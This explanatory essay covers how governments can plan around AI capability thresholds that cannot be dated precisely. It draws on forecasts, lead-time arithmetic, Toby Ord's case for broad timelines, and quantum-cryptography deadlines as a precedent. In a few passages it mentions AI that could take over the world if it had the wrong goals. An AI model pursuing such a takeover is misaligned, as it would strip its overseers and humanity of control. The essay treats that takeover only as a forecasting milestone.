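# Decision-making when AI capability thresholds cannot be precisely dated

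## Thresholds, forecasts and lead times

Many decisions about advanced AI depend on when AI systems will be able to do particular things, such as run a cyberattack unaided or replace most office workers. Forecasters still disagree about these dates by decades. Governments and companies have to decide anyway, because some measures they might want take years to prepare.

Suppose a labour ministry is deciding, at the end of 2026, whether to build an emergency income scheme for office workers. The scheme needs a law, a register of earnings, a payment system and trained staff, and officials estimate that setting these up will take three years. It is meant to protect the millions of people who could quickly lose their salaries if AI becomes able to do any office job as well as a strong professional. Some forecasters expect such AI in 2027, others around 2050. If the ministry builds the scheme too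 early, it pays for staff and computers that sit idle, perhaps for decades, but if it builds too late, people will lose their salaries before the scheme can pay them.

A few terms help to take this decision apart.

A *capability threshold* is a level of AI ability, fixed in advance, at which a stated danger or effect becomes possible. The effect itself may come later. Layoffs, for example, might follow years after AI reached the ministry's threshold, because employers would still have to buy the new system, install it and learn to trust it. The *crossing* is the moment a system first reaches the threshold, whether or not anyone notices. It can easily happen out of public sight. According to dates given by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Anthropic began using its Claude Mythos Preview model internally on February 24, 2026, six weeks before launching it.

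An *arrival distribution* is the set of probabilities that a forecaster gives to the possible dates of a crossing. F(t) is the probability that the crossing has happened by date t. F rises with time but need not reach 100%, since the crossing may never happen. *Dating precision* is how narrow the range of likely dates is. The *planning window* is the period a decision covers, such as a four-year budget. The probability that the crossing falls inside the window is F at the end of the window minus F at the start.

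*Lead time* is the time between deciding on a measure and having it in working order. If a ministry starts at date s and the lead time is L, the scheme is ready at s + L. The probability that it is ready in time is 1 − F(s + L), where F(t) is the probability that the threshold is crossed by date t. With a lead time of three years, a ministry that starts in January 2027 has a scheme in January 2030. If the minister puts the decision off for a year and the crossing comes in 2027, 2028 or 2029, the delay makes little difference, because the finished scheme would have been late anyway (though a half-built one might have helped a bit). The ministry does lose protection against a crossing during 2030, which has probability F(s + L + 1) − F(s + L). Two forecasters who disagree about 2027 can still agree about 2030, and therefore about how much protection the ministry would lose by waiting.

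*Warning time* is the time between the first usable sign that a threshold will be crossed and the crossing itself. If the warning time is longer than the lead time, the ministry can wait for the sign before it starts building. If the lead time is three years and the warning time is only one, the ministry has to start two years before any sign appears, based only on a forecast.

One way around this is to act before AI reaches the threshold, at a set distance below it called a *safety margin*. The ministry could decide to start when AI can do half of all office jobs. But this margin is measured in ability, and the ministry needs time. If the rate of progress doubles, a margin that would have given the ministry three years gives it eighteen months.

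A *trigger* is an observation, agreed in advance, that sets off a stated action. For example, work on the payment system might begin when independent testers confirm that an AI system completes week-long assignments unaided in ten listed occupations. AI companies have made similar promises, called *if-then commitments*. A company promises that if a model has a given capability, specified safeguards will be in place, and that it will delay the model if they are not.

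### How far apart the forecasts are

Three forecasts from 2026 come close to the ministry's threshold, though each dates a somewhat different event.

The earliest comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave their dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. The term means AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work, which is a higher bar than the ministry's. The group also assumes that developers go as fast as is technically feasible, so a pause or a restrictive law would push its dates back.

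Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has a question on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is a loose term for AI that matches people in every area. The question sets four conditions for AGI, and nearly 2,000 forecasters have answered it, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, notes that the criteria include robotics as well as office work. AI could therefore take over all office work before it met the criteria.

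The most distant dates come from a standing panel of AI experts, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel forecasts the year in which most of its members will agree that such a system exists, so if they were slow to recognise it, the date would be later than the actual crossing.

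| Forecast | Figures | Chance of the event before January 2030, when the scheme would be ready |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November | 35–65% before 2028 | At least 35–65% |
| Metaculus, February, from 80,000 Hours | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | Between 25% and 50% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April–May | 80% before 2100; if so, 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 | Under 20% |

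The figures in the last column are calculated. For the expert panel, multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly 20% by 2039, and so less than that by 2030. Multiplying two medians is a rough method, but it is good enough here. The institute also asked superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, and their median year was 2047.

Some of this spread comes from differences in definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. Their median date for the full automation of labour, which requires employers to deploy the machines, was 2116. Even within one definition, the framing of the question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

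Differing definitions do not explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. A small example came in November. Lifland and colleagues all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, absent a deliberate slowdown. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The blogger TheZvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, considered the same milestone and much the same evidence and put the chance for 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". People outside this circle have deeper doubts. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes many premises of such arguments as hotly contested.

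Individual forecasters are often nearly as uncertain as the field as a whole. Earlier in 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the November update, had an 80% interval for AI at the level of top experts that ran from 2027 to sometime after 2050. The philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses that interval in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, has an even wider one.

The forecasts also go out of date quickly. In August, the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's model-based distributions assigned a probability of less than 4% to the speed-up in AI progress that the group believed it was seeing by November. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts how long a software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. Their median forecast was 3.4 hours, but before the survey closed, testers had already measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. A ministry that adopted any of these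 distributions in spring would have had good reason to revise it by winter, when the scheme had barely begun.

### Why a smooth trend does not give a date

Extending a measured trend until it meets a threshold may seem a steadier way to date the threshold than relying on opinion. The computation used to train AI has grown along fairly regular curves, and analysts often track *effective compute*, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms so that they can compare models from different dates. Another popular measure is the *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known time-horizon series.

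Dating a threshold from a trend curve requires knowing how high on the curve the threshold lies, and usually nobody does. One example is the "Automated Coder", the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The AI Futures Project used time horizons to date this milestone, then conceded that it is unclear which horizon corresponds to it, or whether any finite one does. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. He changed his estimate of the threshold while the AI systems stayed the same.

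If the horizon is now h and doubles every d months, it reaches a required level H after d × log2(H/h) months. Dividing H by three removes about 1.6 doublings, so with an illustrative doubling time of four months, the horizon reaches the required level about six months earlier. A large error in H therefore shifts the date only modestly, as long as growth stays exponential. An error in d changes the whole wait proportionally. If no finite horizon is enough, the formula gives no date.

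Measured time horizons also depend heavily on the tasks used. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50%-success time horizon about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a gap of about four times. On a random selection of AI companies' internal tasks, the horizon is shorter than on METR's, by a factor of perhaps two or three. By the same formula, a factor of 20 is more than four doublings, so the choice of tasks can make the same model appear about seventeen months further ahead.

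In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from internal OpenAI and Google data that results on the messy tasks are the ones to trust. He finds that OpenAI's horizon on its real work, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extensions of METR's chart would predict, and that the gap is widening. Redwood Research did not see the shortfall on internal tasks growing rapidly, but the two comparisons differ somewhat, since Naam compares real work with extrapolations and Redwood Research compares it with METR's tasks. Naam's argument seems more relevant to the ministry, because office work looks more like the messy tasks than the checkable ones.

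Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that the best models score near the top and the test no longer distinguishes between them. The ministry's scheme takes three years, so if its trigger names a particular benchmark, that benchmark may be useless before the scheme is finished.

A threshold crossing can be hard to date even after it has happened. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates AI research. Anthropic meets it when the company observes or expects capabilities to advance at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Days later, Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating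 AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed it, based on the policy and a new METR study. Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the study and wrote in a personal capacity.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusually good access to the company's data and staff. It estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice the historical rate, though METR's researchers would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. The threshold is two times, in the middle of that range. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations even for those who saw it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the company's research, according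 to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but says they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If people with months of access cannot settle whether a threshold has been crossed, a labour ministry is unlikely to do better from outside.

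Looser thresholds are even harder to date. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* reports that in 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared AGI achieved, using the modest definition of an AI agent that builds a briefly successful billion-dollar app. It also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered himself "70 to 80% there" and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus rejected the premise that AGI is close. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can plan for the cloud from the valley and rope themselves together before they reach it, but they cannot name the step at which they entered it. On his account, such concepts are most useful from a distance. The ministry can therefore plan around a vague threshold, but it should not wait for everyone to agree that AI has crossed it.

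### What a planner can ask instead of "when?"

"When will AI be able to do office work?" has no answer that the ministry could safely build on. Several narrower questions do better.

*How likely is a crossing within my window?* Suppose the scheme costs 1 billion over twenty years of service and would prevent losses of 20 billion if it were running when the crossing came. It is worth building if the chance of a crossing during those twenty years is above 5%. The expert panel's forecast, the slowest of the three, implies a chance of about 40% by 2050 and less than 20% before 2030, which leaves more than 20% in between. So even the slowest forecast justifies the scheme on these invented costs. The fastest forecast may support it less well. If the crossing comes in 2027, a scheme that takes three years to build will miss it, and the money would do more good spent on a crude measure that takes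 six months.

Lead time is the one quantity that the ministry can largely find out for itself, and the ministry can also change it. Suppose the law and the register take two of the three years and cost little to maintain. Once they exist, the remaining lead time is one year, so a year's warning is enough.

Decision-makers may not get much warning. The AI Futures Project's view changed within three months, largely because of one study inside one company, and Mother Jones points out that companies decide whether outsiders get that kind of access. Ord thinks the uncertainty is very unlikely to resolve before the events arrive.

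TheZvi expects that a company with a superhuman AI researcher would use it to build better AI and would soon have systems that can do all white-collar work. If that is right, the automation of AI research is the sign to watch for, and the ministry will have little time to respond after it. If AI instead takes over office work one occupation at a time, translators and bookkeepers may lose their jobs years before managers do. The ministry can prepare for either order without predicting when any step will happen.

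The ministry has to decide beforehand what it will do when it sees a trigger, including who makes the observation and which official then acts on it. Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend asking how to prepare for a range of futures instead of when AGI will arrive. TheZvi adds that a plan is bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, or if it collapses when nothing happens in 2027. A ministry that passes the law and builds the register now, and ties the payment system to a trigger, has a plan that holds up reasonably well if nothing happens in 2027. It still needs the crude six-month measure in case time is short.

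## Planning with a forecast that spans decades: Toby Ord's argument

The labour ministry's plan works whether a threshold is crossed early or late because nobody had to settle on a date first. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made the general case for planning this way in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay in Forethought's newsletter. Ord thinks most people who work on AI should plan for the whole range of dates that informed people find credible, instead of joining a "short timelines" or "long timelines" camp, as they often do.

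Ord's own forecast is for "transformative AI", which he loosely defines as AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress. He chose this event because it works as a deadline, since plans that produce results only afterwards are likely to be seriously disrupted.

### Why the forecast should be wide

Ord begins with the wide disagreement among experts. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in early 2025 that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. A planner who settles on a narrow range of years has to be nearly sure that one of them is wrong. Ord finds that unreasonable, because when equally well-informed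 people disagree, the other person turns out to have judged better about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is well placed to judge all of their evidence.

Most individual forecasters are also unsure. In every leading estimate that Epoch AI collected in 2023, the date by which there was a 10% chance and the date by which there was a 90% chance were at least fifty years apart. In the same year, Erdil, Kokotajlo and Cotra each drew a distribution for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three curves overlapped considerably and had the same shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord suggests that blending the three would be a reasonable choice for a planner.

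To blend forecasts, the planner multiplies each forecaster's probability for the planning window by that forecaster's weight and adds up the results. Suppose one of three equally weighted forecasters puts a 60% chance on a crossing before 2030. The blend then gives at least 20%, even if the other two rule it out. Similarly, a single forecaster who expects a late crossing keeps some probability on late dates. The blended forecast can be narrow only if the planner gives most of the forecasters almost no weight.

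Ord's own distribution has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. He held to those figures in a July interview, Wiblin's *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), and added that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months.

One weakness of the argument from disagreement is that experts disagree partly about definitions, and blending forecasts of different events produces a wide curve that describes none of them. In the interview, Ord lists this among the common mistakes, but his own essay is open to the same criticism. It gives three examples of a transformative moment: AI becomes able to take over from humanity, makes half of all people permanently unemployable, or doubles the rate of technological progress. A reader on the forum LessWrong replied to the Forethought essay that these could happen years apart, so each needs its own distribution. Another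 reader doubted that the gap could last, because he thought AI that had put half of humanity out of work and doubled technological progress would also be doing AI research extremely fast and would soon become far more capable than people. The first reader became less certain but still thought a gap of some years plausible. If he is right, the ministry should plan around the unemployment milestone and leave the takeover milestone to people who work on AI safety.

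A wide distribution is hard to express as one number. In March, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, four years away, but his 80% interval ran past 2050. Ord points out that almost everyone who hears "four years" will understand something like "between three and five". And if a forecaster names a year and the event doesn't happen by then, people may dismiss the whole forecast. Ord expects this to happen to some extent in 2027, because so many news outlets reported the *AI 2027* scenario as a sharp prediction.

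He therefore divides Kokotajlo's distribution by US presidential term. The last column below adds the implications for the ministry, whose scheme takes three years to build.

| Period | Kokotajlo's probability, March 2026 | If the ministry starts in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | The scheme is unfinished |
| Next term, to January 2033 | 35% | The scheme is ready after the first year |
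| The term after that, to January 2037 | 13% | The scheme is ready |
| Later | 24% | The scheme is ready, perhaps after decades of standing idle |

The next term is the most likely single period, but a planner who prepared only for it would be wrong about two times in three. The numbers have also changed since March. The AI Futures Project's November dates were earlier, so the probability in the top row would now be higher. The ministry could update the table every year using the same method.

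### Hedging, and the case for slow projects

Ord recommends that governments hedge towards early arrival by putting more effort into preparing for early dates than their probability alone would justify. This is because the world will be least prepared if AI comes soon.

In his interview with Wiblin, Ord compares planning under uncertain AI timelines to running a town beside a volcano. Some experts say it could erupt within a year, and others say ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan in case of an early eruption. But if it only writes that plan and the volcano stays quiet for a decade, it will have wasted the time it had to build the earthworks. The town should do both, and the mayor should not simply pick the most convenient date.

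Ord's advice is different for people who already work on making AI go well. He thinks they already hedge strongly towards early arrival, and that some may have slipped from hedging into betting on it. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, it will arrive in a world that nobody can describe in much detail today. Different companies may lead, perhaps after an investment bubble has burst and put today's leaders out of business. Large language models did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. China will have had thirteen years to build up its own chip industry in response to American export controls. Plans closely fitted to the present leaders of companies and governments would be much less useful by then. Ord adds that people who take 2035 seriously can spend less time following the daily AI news.

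They also have time for slow projects, such as founding a research field or climbing the ranks of a government department. Ord gives the example of writing a book. For some years after *The Precipice*, his book on risks to humanity's survival, he thought it was too late to write another, but he now thinks he gave this concern too much weight. A book needs about five years to have real influence, including writing, publication and a year or more for people to read it. Ord puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would have if those five years were certain.

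In general, a project that takes n years and is worth V if it finishes in time has an expected value of V × (1 − F(n)), where F(n) is the probability of a crossing within n years. On Kokotajlo's March forecast, the same book would keep a little under half its value, because his median fell within the five years. If the alternative is a project that finishes almost at once, then on Ord's forecast the book is the better choice if it would do more than 1.25 times as much good, and on Kokotajlo's if it would do somewhat more than twice as much. Ord and Kokotajlo would therefore choose differently only if the book's advantage lay between those figures. In the interview, Ord says that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its expected value, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise do ten or a hundred times as much good as the alternative.

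Few projects have an advantage that large, and the calculation also favours the book by counting it as a full success even if transformative AI arrives a month after it has had an impact, although some books gain influence for decades. Ord adds another drawback of slow projects. Few people work on AI safety now and more will later, so work done today may count for more, and this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. Overall, he guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for AI.

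No individual has to plan for every date. Ord suggests that people specialise, so that someone is working on each plausible period and those well placed to do something now keep doing it. The danger is that everyone picks the same period. A labour ministry, though, has to plan for both early and late dates itself, because if it prepares only for an early one, no other ministry will do the slower work that a later date would allow.

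### Start now, or in a year?

The ministry still has to decide when to begin. If a larger version of its income scheme also has a lead time of three years, delaying the start from January 2027 to January 2028 again matters only if the threshold is crossed in 2030.

That gives a simple rule. Let p be the probability that the crossing falls in the year between the two completion dates, D the loss that the ministry avoids by being ready in that year, and S the saving from waiting. The ministry should start now if

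p × D > S.

Cryptographers compare durations in a related way, with a rule called Mosca's inequality, when they prepare for quantum computers.

Suppose that waiting a year saves 1 billion in salaries, upkeep and interest, and that being unready for a crossing in 2030 would cost households 100 billion. Starting now is then worthwhile if p, the probability of a crossing in 2030, is above 1%. If one forecaster says 4% and another says 2%, the protection is worth 4 billion by the first forecast and 2 billion by the second. Both are more than waiting would save, so the ministry has no reason to spend anything on finding out which forecaster is right.

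Now suppose the ministry's economists lower their estimate of the cost of being late from 100 billion to 30 billion, because employers will take time to replace their staff and a scheme that opens some months late will still help most of the people who need it. The break-even probability rises to about 3.3%, which lies between the two forecasts, so dating precision now matters. The protection is worth 1.2 billion at 4%, so the ministry should start, but only 0.6 billion at 2%, in which case it should wait.

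If the ministry trusts both forecasters equally, it uses the average of 3%, which makes the protection worth 0.9 billion. That is less than the 1 billion it saves by waiting a year, so it waits. This is the correct decision if the 2% forecaster is right, but it gives up a net gain of 0.2 billion if the 4% forecaster is right. Knowing for certain which forecaster is right would therefore be worth half of 0.2 billion, or 100 million, in expectation, which is a tenth of what waiting a year saves. Two forecasts that lie close to the break-even point, one on each side, lead to different decisions, but choosing the wrong one cannot cost much. A better forecast would be worth more if the forecasters were further apart.

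The invented probabilities are fairly close to those in real forecasts. Ord's figure of one chance in five over five years averages 4% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implies roughly 20% by 2039, or about 1.5% a year. Kokotajlo's 35% for the next presidential term averages almost 9% a year. The three define the event differently, so the comparison is loose, but with the first set of costs, the ministry should start under any of them. With the lower cost of being late, it should wait under the expert panel's forecast.

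S should include the value of what officials might learn during a year's wait, if the new evidence could show that the scheme needs a different design. The ministry also needs to know whether the saving recurs. If a cheaper computer system comes on sale in 2028, the ministry saves that money once and should start when the system is available. But it saves the cost of upkeep again in every year it waits. If upkeep makes up the whole saving and p stays at 2%, then under the second set of costs waiting is the better choice every year, and the ministry never builds. That can be the right answer, since the scheme would then cost more each year than its protection was worth.

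None of this helps with a crossing before 2030, for which the ministry needs its version of the evacuation plan. Suppose that, with six months' preparation, it could send flat payments through the existing tax records. This would cost half a billion and prevent 10 billion of losses if the crossing came between mid-2027 and January 2030. The payments would be worthwhile if the probability of a crossing in that period were above 5%. Ord's average rate gives about 10% and Kokotajlo's forecast gives considerably more, but the expert panel's average rate gives just under 4%. The ministry could follow Ord's advice and lean towards the early dates, because the payments cost less than it would save by delaying the larger scheme by a year, and no other measure would be ready.

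### Do planners pay too much attention to forecasts, or too little?

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to developing the most advanced AI models. In *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, April 2025), she argued that people had known for at least two years that the risk of an AI catastrophe was too high and too close, and that it was time to work on solutions. She accepts that a good forecast can inform someone's work and help persuade others. But she thinks a strong measure remains a good idea after most updates to the forecast, and that one that depends on every small update is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing.

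The start-now rule supports her when the stakes are high. With 100 billion at risk, nothing changes when the forecast moves from 4% to 2%, and campaigners against human extinction believe that far more is at risk. But "too close" is itself a coarse forecast, and some decisions depend on the date. Ord's example is whether Europe should build an alternative to the American AI companies. If transformative AI is two years away, there is no point in trying. If it is ten years away, Ord says, the project could be the most important thing to do. A European government cannot avoid the question by looking for a plan that works on either timeline, because the project takes years.

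In *Powerless Predictions* (spring 2025), Anton Leicht makes the opposite complaint, that the people who care most about advanced AI produce careful forecasts and then barely use them in their policy work. For example, campaigners in 2023 and 2024 backed laws that applied to models above a fixed amount of training computation, but did not allow for how quickly such thresholds would become imprecise.

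Leicht's remedy is for an organisation to pick one narrow prediction and stake most of its work on it. Leicht argues that companies and governments have strong economic and military reasons to press on with AI, so campaigners make progress mainly in short periods when politicians are suddenly willing to act, such as after the first serious misuse or the first visible wave of layoffs. By then it is too late to start writing proposals and looking for allies. An organisation that expects layoffs to come before catastrophes should therefore hire people and draft laws with layoffs in mind, and ally itself with the unions, so that it has credibility on the subject when the layoffs begin. If it has bet wrongly, it may become nearly obsolete, a risk Leicht considers worth taking.

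Leicht and Ord both want the field as a whole to cover the range of possibilities while each part specialises, although their advice sounds opposed. Ord would divide the work mainly by date, and Leicht by what happens first. Both schemes fail if everyone makes the same bet. Leicht trusts funders, public attention and private ingenuity to keep the bets varied, and warns against organisations drifting into similar decisions. Ord suspects that AI safety professionals may already have drifted into a shared bet on early arrival. Leicht's advice is for campaign groups, which others can replace if they bet wrongly and close, whereas a country has only one labour ministry.

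### Forecasting the decisions instead

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, a post on the newsletter of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, instead recommends forecasting when people will make the most important decisions about AI. They will make many of those decisions in the years before and after a capability crossing, and have probably made some already. This counts against Ord's treatment of transformative AI as a deadline, since a book published after the crossing could still influence what people do with the technology.

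The post works through a career choice. Someone can start a policy job in January 2027, or first take a two-year master's degree and then be 40% more effective each year until 2036, after which the degree makes no difference. If transformative AI came at the end of 2033 and nothing counted afterwards, the two options would tie, because seven years of ordinary work equals five years at 1.4 times the effect. The post then replaces the single date with rough estimates by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, of how the important decisions are spread over time. It multiplies each period's share of those decisions by leverage, or how much one person's work can change the outcome. It gives early dates more leverage because fewer people are working on the problem now and because they can aim at companies and politicians they already know. The resulting shares are called DIAL, for "decision importance,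 adjusted for leverage".

| Period | Share of important decisions (Greenblatt) | Leverage | DIAL share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

Without the leverage column, the degree scores slightly higher than starting work at once, by 63 points to 60, because the graduate misses the first 15% but does 1.4 times as much with the next 45%. With leverage included, starting at once scores 87 and the degree scores 60.

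The result depends heavily on the 3 at the top of the leverage column, which Multiplier took from survey answers to a somewhat different question and describes as quite possibly "totally wrong". By the same arithmetic, the degree is no longer the better choice once early leverage exceeds 1.2. The student would have to decide whether work before 2029 counts for at least a fifth more than work in the following years, and a more exact date for transformative AI would not settle that question.

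Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note the organisation calls rough, disputes that early dates always have the most leverage. It compares full automation of AI research by 2027, 2035 and 2045. With more time, people working on AI safety can gather money, staff and knowledge. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10–25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources by roughly two to six. But governments will probably have taken up the problem by then, which leaves less for a small community to add. Forethought concludes that researchers who can start immediately should probably concentrate on the early dates, while people who give money have more leverage if AI research is automated around 2035. It favours dates more than ten years away for work on how well the future goes once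 humanity has avoided an AI takeover.

DIAL suits people who want to influence how AI turns out. It is harder to check than an ordinary forecast because no test can show that a quarter of the important decisions fell between 2029 and 2032. The labour ministry has the narrower job of paying people who lose their salaries, so it needs to know the chance that AI reaches its threshold in 2030, even if people make few important decisions that year.

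## Two precedents: quantum codebreaking and the Thames flood defences

Long before advanced AI, governments had to plan for thresholds they could not date. Several governments have set deadlines for replacing today's encryption, although a quantum computer large enough to break it may be five years away or twenty. London's flood defences will eventually become too low, so the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, measures sea levels and bases its building work on them.

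### Mosca's inequality

Public-key encryption lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. It relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time. A large enough quantum computer, which calculates with quantum states instead of ordinary bits, could solve them. Nobody is known to have built one, and Mondaq's *Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) gives mainstream estimates of five to twenty years until one exists. The replacement, post-quantum cryptography, runs on today's computers and uses problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

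The harm can start before the threshold is crossed. Attackers can copy and store encrypted messages now, then read them once a quantum computer can break the encryption, a practice known as "harvest now, decrypt later". A hospital that changes its encryption on the day someone announces such a computer protects only the messages it sends afterwards.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace their encryption before anyone builds the machine, and sooner still if their systems protect long-term secrets. The rule that bears his name compares three durations. In Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?*, an explainer from a security vendor, X is the number of years the data must stay secret, Y is the number of years the upgrade takes and Z is the number of years until the machine exists. An organisation is in trouble if

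X + Y > Z.

This is because the last message under the old encryption goes out in year Y and must stay secret for X years after that.

Suppose a hospital must keep patient records secret for 25 years and needs eight years to change its systems. X + Y is 33, and the latest mainstream estimate puts the machine 20 years away, so the hospital is too late on all of these estimates. A message sent s years from now is exposed if s + X is greater than Z. With a machine 20 years away, attackers will be able to read everything the hospital sends until it finishes the upgrade, along with anything they stored in the past five years. Each year cut from the upgrade protects one more year of records whether the machine is five years away or twenty, so the hospital doesn't need a better forecast to decide to start.

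By contrast, the date matters a good deal to a building firm that has to keep its bids secret for two years and can upgrade in four. The firm is already too late if the machine arrives within six years, but it can wait 14 years to start if the machine is 20 years away.

The inequality treats Z as a single known number. A planner who has a probability distribution for the arrival date can use F(X + Y), the probability that the machine exists within X + Y years. This is also the probability that attackers will read the last of the old messages while they still need to be secret. Utimaco quotes Mosca's April 2015 estimate of a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key encryption by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. A forecaster who held those odds and has seen no such machine by the end of 2026 should now put the chance by 2031 at five in twelve,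 or about 42%. On that forecast, the building firm has at least a 42% chance of exposing its last bids if it starts today. Whether that justifies the expense depends on what the bids are worth, which the inequality omits but the start-now rule, p × D > S, includes.

Digital signatures, which prove who issued a document or a software update, usually have a shorter deadline sum. An attacker gains little by storing signatures today, because the danger is that new ones will be forged once the machine exists. X is therefore close to zero, and the organisation only has to finish the upgrade before the machine arrives. One exception is equipment that checks software updates with code fixed at manufacture. If it will still be in service when the machine arrives, it needs the new signatures from the day it leaves the factory.

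### Deadlines without a date for the machine

*Timelines for migration to post-quantum cryptography*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in March 2025, gives large organisations until 2028 to find out where they use vulnerable encryption and draw up a plan, until 2031 to upgrade their most important systems, and until 2035 to finish. The NCSC arrived at 2035 by adding ten years to 2025, because it believes ten years is enough for standards to appear, for suppliers to build products around them and for most organisations to adopt them. It did not say when a quantum computer would be able to break the vulnerable encryption.

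A deadline calculated this way is the earliest that organisations can reasonably meet, but it may still be too late. If the machine arrives in 2030, it will come before both the 2031 and 2035 deadlines. The NCSC limits the damage by putting the most important systems first. It also accepts that an organisation may decide to run an old system until it is due for replacement, or to tolerate the risk.

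The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets encryption standards for federal agencies. In November 2024 it published a draft schedule for retiring quantum-vulnerable encryption, and it finished the schedule in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* (2026), NIST will "deprecate" the old methods after 2030, meaning data owners may keep using them if they assess and accept the risk. After 2035 it will disallow them. The draft deprecated only the weaker keys after 2030, according to the guide *Quantum Security & PQC*, but the final version covers every approved key size, according to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026).

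The larger change came in the White House's *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), an executive order of June 22. It set earlier deadlines for the government's most valuable and sensitive systems, which had previously come under the general federal target of 2035.

| Who set the deadline | What it covers | Deadline | Change in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | Highest-priority systems | 2031 | New in March 2025, then kept |
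| NCSC | All systems | 2035 | New in March 2025, then kept |
| White House | Most sensitive federal systems, agreeing keys | End of 2030 | Earlier |
| White House | Most sensitive federal systems, signatures | End of 2031 | Earlier |
| NIST | Old methods allowed only at the owner's risk | After 2030 | Extended to all key sizes |
| NIST | Old methods disallowed | After 2035 | None |

Some expected dates for the machine have also moved earlier. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Cybersecurity Vendors Are Preparing for the Post-Quantum Era* reports a shift from 2035 to possibly 2030. Microsoft now expects to build a scalable quantum computer by 2029, in half the time it first projected, according to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, and the internet company Cloudflare warned in April that the danger was approaching faster than people had thought. Google aims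 to replace its own encryption by 2029, according to Computer Weekly's *Shrinking PQC timeline highlights immediate risk to data security* (2026).

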